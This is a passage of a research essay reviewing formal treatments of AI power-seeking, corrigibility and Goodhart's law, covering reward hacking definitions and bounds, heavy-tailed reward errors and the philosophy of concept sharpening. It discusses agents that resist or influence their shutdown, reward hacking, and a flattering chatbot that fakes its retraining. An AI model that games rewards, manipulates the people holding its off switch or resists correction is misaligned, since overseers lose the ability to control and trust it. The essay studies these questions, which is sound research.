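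Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions if power is to remain even weakly convergent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with any outcome but one prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain. In the second, it would still face it one time in six. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second position, where it gets that outcome one time in two rather than one time in three. Unless you know which kind of agent is more common, you can't say which position an agent with unknown goals will probably choose.

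This removes much of the thesis's predictive use, but not in the case that worries people most. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI system with a good chance of taking over everything than of one that has to live among rivals, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up other things it values, like a quiet life.

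### Power over people

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't answer Thorstad's charge of "premise shifting". The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival needs the premise that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. But Turner and colleagues' theorems are about an agent's ability to achieve its goals, which is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea.

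Thorstad argues that the theorems support a different premise, that an agent that already wants to disempower humanity would resist being switched off. That premise matters to the wider argument, but it doesn't show that agents would want to disempower anyone. The 2021 paper suggests that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but it calls this a conjecture and says that its results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

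Tarsney's example of ordering pizza shows how much the two kinds of power can differ. Several friends all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if one of them suggested any other topping, the rest would agree. Each friend is certain to get any pizza they suggest, so each has absolute power over the choice of pizza, and one friend's power doesn't reduce another's.

A reader of Turner's post made a similar point in different terms. If agents tend to keep their options open, they should tend to avoid irreversible changes, which sounds reassuring. The 2021 paper suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, because that would reduce its options. Turner replied that agents keep their options open only until they can use them. An agent that has reached the outcome it was after has no more reason to be careful with the vase.

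The best defence of the theorems is that the two kinds of power are harder to separate in the case of an off switch. If people can switch an agent off, an agent that makes sure it stays on takes that ability away from them, whether or not it wants to rule them. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous among agents who want different things and won't defer to one another. Clark reaches the same conclusion without counting goals. An agent that is sure of its goal, and sees no value in being corrected, does worse by that goal whenever somebody might override it, so it has a reason to make an override less likely. It could do this without hurting anyone, for instance by influencing the people who hold the switch.

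This makes the theorems relevant to corrigibility, but it isn't enough to support the argument about human survival, because stopping people from pressing one button is much less than taking control of their future. Clark also concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

The economist's version of the idea, in which agents compete for scarce resources, would be closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Turner agreed with a review of his post in which John Wentworth explained why this version is hard to express in an MDP. Each state describes the whole world at once, so the model has no separate parts for agents to own, fight over or ignore. Wentworth would have started from a world with parts, in which a few nearby things, such as the resource counts in a strategy game, determine what happens far away. Agents whose goals concern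 distant things would then have to compete for the same few nearby ones.

### The four questions

The 2019 paper mentions sceptics who thought power-seeking was a human quirk that machines need not share. Turner wanted to settle that argument with theorems showing that the tendency comes from the structure of the environment, and to an extent they do show this. Thorstad wanted to know whether the same theorems support a conclusion about human extinction, which a result can fail to do even if it answers Turner's question well.

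Only the dead end and the detour refuted a claim that Turner had made about POWER itself. Dreamland contradicts none of the theorems, and if anything it is an application of one. It refutes the inference from the theorem to a forecast about shutdown. That inference assumes a particular list of outcomes, and this assumption is the best candidate here for a hidden lemma. Nobody has yet made it a condition of the theorem, for example by saying when two states are different enough to count separately. Until somebody does, merging the sheep-counting states because they lead to the wrong answer would be monster-adjustment of the kind Rho practised on the urchin.

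Turner and Tadepalli arrived at retargetability without a counterexample. They broadened the concept of power-seeking by asking what the proof used, as Crelle and others did when they allowed polyhedra to have bent faces.

The random program and the meek friends now arguably count as powerful or power-seeking, while some familiar cases no longer do. A prison guard whose orders dictate his every move has power over the prisoners but no choices, so his POWER is the lowest possible. Bostrom's pi-calculating superintelligence is harder to place. It is the standard example of a power-seeker, but the theorems are about how many goals favor seeking power, and this agent has only one goal.

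## What happened to Goodhart's law when it was stated formally?

In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the failures that people call Goodhart's law into four kinds. A company that judges its chatbot's answers by their length could meet all of them:

1. Regressional: length is only a rough guide to quality, so the longest answers are usually not as good as their length suggests.
2. Extremal: among answers of up to a page, longer ones tend to be better. Nobody checked whether this holds for answers of fifty pages, and it doesn't.
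3. Causal: informative answers are long because they contain a lot. Padding a poor answer makes it longer without making it more informative.
4. Adversarial: a contractor who is paid by length and doesn't care about quality pads the answers on purpose.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional kind as the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can allow for the noise. The extremal kind is harder to foresee, since a system may behave well until somebody scales it up. The 2018 paper also put the four kinds into mathematical notation, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes. The later theorems didn't treat the four kinds separately. Most were about how far a measure and a goal can diverge, whatever the cause.

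### Hackable pairs

A designer who can't write down the reward that matters has to train an agent on a stand-in, or proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when this is safe. They began with a simpler question: when could improving a policy according to the proxy make it worse according to the true reward? They called two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that the functions rank in opposite orders:

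J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under the first function, and J₂(π) is its expected total under the second.

Suppose an agent can bring about any of three outcomes, or choose among them at random with whatever odds it likes. These are four of its policies:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| First outcome for certain | 2 | 3 |
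| Second outcome for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Third outcome for certain | 0 | 0 |
| 45% chance of the first outcome, otherwise the third | 0.9 | 1.35 |

The two functions rank the outcomes in the same order and differ only in the value they assign to the first. But the true reward is higher for the second outcome than for the gamble, and the proxy is higher for the gamble, so the pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly always so. Their main theorem applies in any environment with finitely many states and actions, provided the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every slight variation on it. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. (The abstract mentions only the second possibility, but the theorem allows both.)

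The reason is that expected reward is linear in the probabilities of outcomes. Let p be the chance of the first outcome and q the chance of the second. The true reward is 2p + q and the proxy is 3p + q. If the agent raises p by 0.1, it can lower q by up to 0.2 without reducing the true reward, and by up to 0.3 without reducing the proxy. So if it lowers q by 0.25, the true reward falls by 0.05 and the proxy rises by 0.05. The agent can make the same trade, or a smaller version of it, from any policy that leaves room to raise p and lower q. Such trades are impossible only if the two functions have the same exchange rate between p and q, in which case they rank every policy the same way. In a full MDP, visit counts replace p and q. They record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state.

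Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds for the set of policies that come close to the best proxy score, so ignoring bad policies that a competent agent won't use doesn't avoid the problem. In the example, a policy with a 94% chance of the first outcome and a 6% chance of the third scores 1.88 on the true reward and 2.82 on the proxy. A policy with a 90% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second scores 1.90 and 2.80. Both are nearly the best available, but the two reward functions rank them in opposite orders.

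### Harmless hacking

An agent that maximises the proxy in this example chooses the first outcome with certainty, which is also the best choice under the true reward, yet the pair counts as hackable. It would still be hackable if the proxy's 3 were replaced with 2.001, because hackability has no degrees. A 49.99% chance of the first outcome would then score higher than the second outcome on the proxy but 0.0002 lower on the true reward.

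Skalse and colleagues are careful to say that "hackable" doesn't mean hacking will happen. If it did, this would be a clear case of concept stretching. They call their definition "arguably too strict", but chose it because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through or where it will stop, so a guarantee has to cover every pair of policies. They also point out that the definition is symmetrical, although the worry is only about policies that score high on the proxy and low on the true reward. A policy with a low proxy score and a high true one also makes the proxy hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change and then abandon it for a higher proxy score.

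The word therefore works like "breakable". Most things in a house are breakable, and it is useful to know which ones aren't, but that a cup could break doesn't mean it will. The paper sometimes claims more than this supports. It concludes that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", and that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values. The first half of the quotation follows from the theorem, but the second doesn't, as the table above shows. The paper does warn against drawing strong conclusions.

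Some later readers have returned to the ordinary meaning of reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with defining it as a regime in which optimising the proxy "strictly decreases" expected true performance. That is closer to what most people mean by the term, but the theorem uses a different definition.

### Smaller sets of policies

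Skalse and colleagues' own solution was to restrict the set of policies. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because the omitted room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. The first proxy is unhackable only because the robot can't randomise. If it could, that proxy would rank a 60% chance of cleaning the attic above certainly cleaning the kitchen.

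Their second theorem generalised this positive result. They argued that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor gives every policy the same value. The proof gradually moves the reward function towards its negative. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, so the proof stops at the first tie. The new ranking then differs from the original only in treating two policies as equal.

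The theorem was false as stated, and nobody noticed for a few years. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof works only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line. The simplest counterexample is a set of two policies. If the true reward ranks one above the other, a second reward function can rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, and none of these makes it an interesting unhackable partner. The sliding argument fails because the first tie leaves all the policies tied. The 2026 paper adds the missing condition to the theorem and leaves the rest of the proof unchanged. This is almost exactly what Lakatos described as lemma-incorporation, though the paper doesn't mention him.

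The same paper extends the definition to world models, an agent's internal models of how its actions change its surroundings. It calls a true and an imperfect model exploitable if they rank two policies in opposite orders. The original proof doesn't work here because expected reward isn't linear in the probabilities in a world model. A more general argument shows that exploitability is still unavoidable on rich sets of policies, and it gives the theorem about rewards as a special case. However, restricting the agent to finitely many policies no longer guarantees that exploitability can be avoided.

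The authors therefore relaxed the definition. A pair is ε-exploitable only if each model prefers its own favourite by more than ε. If the imperfect model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability at any step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such disagreement can arise as long as the agent's effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. A similar tolerance would help with rewards too. The proxy that values the first outcome at 3 would count as hackable only for tolerances below 0.2, and the one that values it at 2.001 only for tolerances below about 0.00025.

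### Hacking relative to a baseline

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability to a set of just two policies, the newly trained one and a reference policy. On such a set, unhackability requires only that the proxy and the true reward don't rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, had already built a definition around a comparison of this sort. They wanted to exclude absurd proxies, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Optimising that would give terrible results, but nobody would call it hacking, because it was never a reasonable proxy. They also wanted a threshold, so that mediocre results wouldn't automatically count as hacking. They used a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, for both purposes. A function is a proxy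 if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. A policy trained to maximize average speed learned to park cars on a highway's entry ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind the parked ones waited indefinitely.

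By this definition, the proxy in the three-outcome example isn't hackable, since the policy that maximises it gets the highest possible true reward. Apart from ties, every pair that Laidlaw and colleagues call hackable is also hackable for Skalse and colleagues, so the new concept is much narrower. It also leaves out some cases that it probably shouldn't. The cleaning robot that sweeps up potted plants to collect more dirt earns 4 by the reward its owner intended. Suppose the base policy walks past the off button, which the caretaker presses half the time, and then picks a room at random. That policy earns half of 7, or 3.5, so the plant-sweeping robot does better and isn't hacking. Compared with a base policy that always picks the kitchen and earns 5, the robot is hacking, although the owner has the same complaint about the plants in both cases.

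### The bound

The main attraction of the definition is what Laidlaw and colleagues could prove with it. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then, for any policy that goes only where the base policy sometimes goes:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

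The term χ², or chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies behave. It is a sum with one term for each combination of state and action. Each term is the square of the change in that combination's frequency, divided by its frequency under the base policy.

The proof explains why this particular measure appears:

1. Rescale both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy.
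2. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. What remains is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the base policy it averages 0, with a variance of 1 − r².
3. A new policy can raise the average of this remainder only by doing some things more often and others less often. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, shows that the average can't exceed √(1 − r²) times √χ².
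4. Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

If the base policy in the three-outcome example picks each outcome a third of the time, the correlation is about 0.98. Switching to a policy that always picks the first outcome gives a χ² divergence of 2. The bound then guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.89, and the actual rise is 1.

The bound gives no information about a policy that does something the base policy never does. It can also be too conservative. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a case where some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side can't rise above zero. Someone who relied on the bound in such a case would avoid reward hacking by staying with the base policy.

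### Experiments with penalties

The bound suggests training an agent on the proxy minus a penalty for large values of χ². Developers already do something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model learns to score well with a reward model trained on people's judgements. The usual penalty in RLHF is KL divergence, which also measures how far apart two probability distributions are, but it applies to the language model's choice of action in each state, not to how often the language model reaches each state.

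Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs:

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
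| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy, so all five settings contain reward hacking as the paper defines it. The insulin simulator shows why the states a policy visits matter. Its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which hardly changes its actions, and end up with a patient whose glucose is far outside the healthy range. For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty differ only in the formula, because each answer counts as a single action.

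These are good results, with two qualifications. First, the table shows each penalty at its best strength, and finding that strength required the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. The χ² penalty did tend to work over a wider range of strengths, though. Second, the chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, which wasn't used directly for training because it, too, was found to be hackable.

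### How heavy is the tail?

A different group of theorems leaves out policies and rewards. In this model a measure is the sum of the goal and an error, and "optimising" means keeping only the options with the highest measured scores. The result depends on how common very large errors are.

Suppose half of all job candidates are good and half are bad. A good candidate's test score is 1 plus an error, and a bad candidate's score is just the error. An employer considers only candidates above some cutoff. The table shows what share of them are good, for three kinds of error:

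| Cutoff | Bell curve (standard deviation 1) | Exponential (chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ) | Power law (chance of exceeding x is 1/x², for x above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | just over 50% |

With bell-curve errors, a stricter cutoff always helps. Being good adds a point, so a good candidate needs an error of only 9 to score 10, while others need an error of 10, which is far rarer. With exponential errors, a stricter cutoff stops helping. With power-law errors, it does harm, and at a cutoff of 100 the employer would do about as well picking candidates at random, since errors of 99 and 100 are about equally common.

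In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results of this sort for errors that are independent of the goal. They call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. For power-law errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. Even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, choosing less than the top 14% may be counterproductive, and safely choosing only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. They also describe an "infinite" version of the law, in which the worst options have the most erratic errors, so the highest scores come from the worst options and the goal falls without limit.

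Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied the idea to RLHF. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Their first theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, a new model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x². The original model gets more than 1,000 once in a million answers. Training it to do so once in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. Training it instead to get more than 100,000 once in ten thousand answers also adds at least 10, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.001. With an exponential tail, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

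If the extreme rewards are all error, the model scores very highly but is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such a model exists whenever the tail is heavy, but they acknowledge that training won't necessarily find one. They also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the model's true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes usefulness rise without limit.

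They then measured the tails of two open reward models by scoring thousands of random and machine-written texts. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for texts with unusually high scores also found little to exploit. A model that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

Training on such reward models should therefore be safe, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors aren't independent of usefulness. In Lakatos's terms, which they don't use, the experiments are a global counterexample to the hope that light tails are enough. The condition the experiments violate is independence.

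### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is hard to replace with a weaker assumption. In an example from one of Kwa and colleagues' footnotes, usefulness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Errors follow their own bell curve for answers within one unit of average usefulness and are zero for all other answers. The measure is unbiased and has light tails, but the highest scores come almost entirely from answers near the average with large errors. As scores rise, the footnote gives the limit of the selected answers' usefulness as 0. It should be 1, because the most useful answers within that range need the smallest errors to score highly, but either way usefulness doesn't grow without limit.

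In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of independence. They found that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers still falls to zero, but the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error. They called this case benign. It had previously counted as weak Goodhart, which was an odd label because it implied that optimisation was useless even though it kept improving the goal.

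The other example reverses the usual lesson that heavier-tailed errors are worse. In this example, options that are worse by the goal tend to have larger errors. Above a high cutoff m, the average value of the goal is roughly 1/m² for one heavy-tailed error and 1/m³ for another with a lighter tail. At a cutoff of 10, these averages are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, so the lighter tail gives the worse result. You therefore can't judge from tail weight alone whether a measure is safe to optimise.

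Majka and El-Mhamdi also changed what counts as a strong case of Goodhart's law. In the earlier paper, the law is strong if measure and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. In the later paper's table of definitions, it is strong only if the goal falls to its lowest possible value, and weak if the goal stays below its highest. The employer with power-law errors, whose share of good candidates falls from 80% to 50%, is a strong case under the earlier definition and a weak one under the later.

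### What the measure leaves out

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) models an agent that divides its effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation checks. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes this result, by Wang and Huang, as a proof that such an agent must under-invest in the dimensions that the evaluation omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved a stronger result in 2020, under economic assumptions. According to Skalse and colleagues, they showed that a proxy that omits some of the things people care about can lead to arbitrarily low true reward if marginal utility decreases and opportunity costs increase.

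Wang and Huang's model keeps the evaluation fixed, a setting they call the Goodhart regime. In the "Campbell regime", the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The usual remedy in the Goodhart regime is to check more dimensions, but an agent in the Campbell regime can undermine the checks. Wang and Huang offer only conjectures about the Campbell regime.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) considers a reward that depends on what an AI system says, although its user cares about what it does. A system can promise to read each file individually and then process them all in one batch. Nine human raters couldn't reliably tell the difference from the text alone. The paper classes its theorem about this as regressional Goodhart, but it could equally be causal, since improving the promise doesn't change the behaviour. The 2018 categories distinguish between mechanisms, so a theorem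 that shows only that two quantities diverge may fit several of them.

### The four questions

The researchers wanted different things from a definition. Skalse and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold however training went, which led them towards a very demanding idea of safety. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a way to prevent reward hacking, so they needed a definition that some realistic proxies could meet. The work on tails started from Goodhart's saying and examined when it is true.

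Only a few of the counterexamples refuted a theorem. The set of two policies did, and the theorem was repaired by lemma-incorporation. The harmless pair of rewards refutes nothing, because it fits Skalse and colleagues' definition perfectly, but it is a reason to want another definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues supplied. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward. This requirement resembles monster-barring, since it excludes the absurd cases by definition, but step 2 of their proof also depends on it. The χ² penalty is more clearly proof-generated, since it came from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, while practitioners were using KL divergence.

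Hackability covers all four of the 2018 variants but can't distinguish them, because it depends only on whether two rankings disagree. The theorems about independent errors concern the regressional variant and suggest that it isn't always easy to overcome. With power-law errors, allowing for the noise means preferring a candidate who scores 2.1 to one who scores 100. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound deals mainly with the extremal variant, since it limits how far a policy may go from the conditions in which people saw the correlation. The causal variant has no theorem here, although cars parked on a ramp are a good example of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that the causal variant will look much like the regressional one in experiments.

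The adversarial variant has the least formal support. The same paper says that its models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, Majka and El-Mhamdi leave adversaries to future work, and the Campbell regime remains a conjecture. A bank that invents a new kind of asset to get round a monetary target is an adversary in this sense, so the theorems are least informative about the cases closest to Goodhart's own.

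## Were the informal ideas sharpened or replaced?

The theorems about Goodhart's law tell us little about the bankers Goodhart had in mind. Later theorems may fill that gap, or it may mean that the mathematics is now about something else. Corrigibility and power-seeking raise the same question. There are three possible answers, and different evidence would favour each:

1. Researchers discovered what the word had meant all along. If so, people working separately should arrive at equivalent definitions, just as surveyors measuring the same hill should get the same height.
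2. The word had no settled meaning in some cases, and researchers decided them. Their definition should then agree with earlier usage wherever that usage was clear.
3. Researchers changed the subject. Some clear cases will then get the opposite verdict, and old disputes will go on, because one side can fairly reply that it was talking about something else.

### True names

John Wentworth made the case for discovery in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He argued that some concepts have a "True Name", a mathematical definition that keeps working as intended however hard someone optimises against it. He was replying to the many people who think that every measure is an imperfect stand-in, and that Goodhart's law will therefore defeat any attempt to define what we want.

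In Wentworth's example, engineers are building a secure device that leaks a faint radio signal. They make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside the device, but a clever adversary uses more complicated statistics and learns about those signals anyway. The engineers should have required zero mutual information. For an internal signal X and a leaked signal Y, this is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

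where the sum covers every pair of values. It is zero only if each pair occurs exactly as often as it would if the two signals were unrelated.

Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, because a high Y goes with −1 as often as with 1. But an adversary who sees that Y is 0 knows X exactly. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify X. If the mutual information were zero, the adversary could learn nothing about X from Y by any analysis.

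An inexact definition can still resist Goodhart's law. If a stand-in is within ε of the true value for every option, the option that maximises it has a true value at most 2ε below the best. The damage comes from stand-ins that are accurate for familiar options but very wrong for others.

Mutual information is a good example of a True Name, but its guarantee is narrower than it sounds. Suppose the secret key is one random bit, the device's power use is another, and the radio signal is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the power use alone has any mutual information with the key, but someone who measures both can work out the key. The engineers needed to consider the mutual information between the key and everything the adversary could observe, taken together. The definition of mutual information is still right, but engineers can apply it to the wrong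 signals.

Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to show, mathematically and by experiment, that systems that satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. Corrigibility was one of Wentworth's candidates, but so far no definition of it has passed. The utility-indifferent agent of 2015 would give up nothing to influence its shutdown button, yet it built an arm to press the button when a coin landed tails. Nayebi's agent waits for approval and doesn't lie, but it may choose which true things to say in order to win approval for a bad plan.

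POWER is no better as a quantity to penalise. It is lowest for an agent with no choices left, such as the prison guard who only follows orders. If designers penalised an agent for having high POWER, the agent could therefore reduce the penalty by committing itself irrevocably to a single plan, even a plan to take control of everyone else.

Computability is the model case of convergence between formal definitions. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others defined "computable function" in very different-looking ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Formal accounts of power have converged only in part. Tarsney mentions "close conceptual parallels" between his formalisations of power and instrumental convergence and another author's. His account and Turner's agree about the extremes, where one agent can bring about any outcome it likes and another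 is dead, but they can disagree about Dreamland, the network of sheep-counting states. Tarsney wrote after Turner, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who had never read each other.

Researchers agree even less about corrigibility and reward hacking. They have published several definitions of a shutdownable agent, which cover different cases. The proxy with three outcomes is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, but not under Laidlaw and colleagues'. Somebody may still find a True Name for these ideas, but the current definitions of each don't seem to describe the same concept.

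### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. He imagined a cat that suddenly grows gigantic. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether the creature is still one. Shapiro (2025) says more generally, in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, that a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Shapiro quotes an example from a dictionary of philosophy. If one woman supplies an egg, another carries the child and a third brings it up, there is no point in asking which is the real mother.

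Waismann thought mathematical words were exempt from open texture, because giving the three sides of a triangle describes it completely. Shapiro asks about three-sided figures in a space whose curvature varies, where it isn't clear what counts as a straight line. "Polyhedron" is another counterexample. Euclid proved theorems about polyhedra without a definition that settled whether a picture frame was one, so mathematicians had to decide when the question came up. In *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, Tanswell (2017) also uses Lakatos to argue that mathematical concepts have open texture. Tanswell concludes that mathematicians can practise conceptual engineering, which means deliberately assessing and improving concepts instead of only analysing the ones they have.

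Even computability, the best example of discovery, involved some decisions. One was whether to count functions like the Ackermann function, which Shapiro mentions. It grows so fast that working out its value for the inputs 5 and 5 would take more particles than the universe contains, and early critics of the new definitions denied that such functions were computable. Another was how to treat functions that have no value for some inputs, as division has none when you divide by 0. On the standard definition, a program computes such a function if it gives the right answer where there is one and otherwise gives none, typically by running forever. The logicians Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that the program should report that there is no answer.

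The theory depends on this detail. If we list all the programs that take a number and are meant to return one, we can write a program that takes n, runs the nth program on n, and adds 1 to the result. It seems to differ from every program on the list, including itself. On the standard definition there is no contradiction, because the program runs forever when given its own number. Shapiro thinks that nothing in the usage of the 1930s favoured either definition, and that the standard one was adopted because it was fruitful.

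If alignment theorists were deciding open cases in the same way, their definitions should overturn no clear ones. Some of the examples from the three case histories fit this description and others don't:

| Case | Earlier usage | Formal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that chooses at random whether to postpone its shutdown | Unsettled: is this "trying" to prevent shutdown? | Scores highest for Neutrality |
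| Agent that retires to Dreamland | Unsettled: are states of mind a kind of power? | At least as much POWER as outside, for most reward functions |
| Flattering chatbot that fakes its retraining | Incorrigible | Can satisfy Thornley's and Thorstad's definitions |
| Prison guard with no choices | Has power over the prisoners | Lowest possible POWER |
| Banker who invents an asset outside the rule | Standard example of Goodhart's law | Not covered by the theorems about independent errors |

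Only the first two cases are like the picture frame. Nobody had asked whether such agents were corrigible, so a definition had to either include or exclude them. The chatbot is different, because Soares and colleagues said explicitly that a corrigible system doesn't deceive its programmers. Calling the chatbot corrigible because it meets a definition of shutdown would contradict a judgment that was already clear.

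Earlier usage can also give two answers instead of none. Shapiro's example is "the same size". You might say that there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, because a part is smaller than the whole, or that there are equally many, because you can pair each whole number with its double. Both principles had seemed part of what "same size" meant, and they never conflict for finite collections. Cantor kept the pairing principle and dropped the other. The philosopher Paolo Mancosu has shown that mathematicians could have done the reverse, though the theory would have been clumsier. So settling the example that Soares used to explain deconfusion was partly a matter of choosing between two sensible principles.

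Corrigibility also seems to combine two principles, deferring to people and serving their interests. These never conflict in the original off-switch game, because the human approves exactly the actions that are good for her. They do conflict in the example about deleting files, where the assistant serves the human best by sometimes running the code without asking. A theorist has to give one principle priority, and the word "corrigible" doesn't determine which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave priority to the human's interests, while Nayebi gave it to deference.

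We might ask whether "corrigible" still means what it did in 2015. Waismann considered a similar question about whether "time" changed its meaning when people learned to measure it. He thought the question used "too blurred an expression", because no precise rules had governed the word beforehand. Shapiro says the same about "computable". This is a good answer for the agent that chooses at random, but it is less convincing for the chatbot, where we can compare the old verdict with the new one without defining "meaning".

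### Changing the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would not have minded if a new concept classified some cases differently from the old one. He used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that he allowed considerable differences between the two. For example, people used to count whales as fish, but biologists stopped because a concept of fish that excluded whales was more useful to them. On Carnap's view, a concept can have several replacements for different purposes, and none is the correct one.

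P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing the concepts in a philosophical problem changes the subject instead of solving the problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder (2018) argues in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that this was more than a complaint about irrelevance, because Strawson was thinking of puzzles in which an argument looks sound but its conclusion looks unacceptable. To solve such a puzzle, you have to find the mistake and explain why it was tempting.

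Pinder illustrates this with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there is no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate seems to be neither. If you replace "warm" and "cold" with temperature as measured by a thermometer, the puzzle disappears, since at least one of them has misjudged the temperature. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with the original argument or why it looked right.

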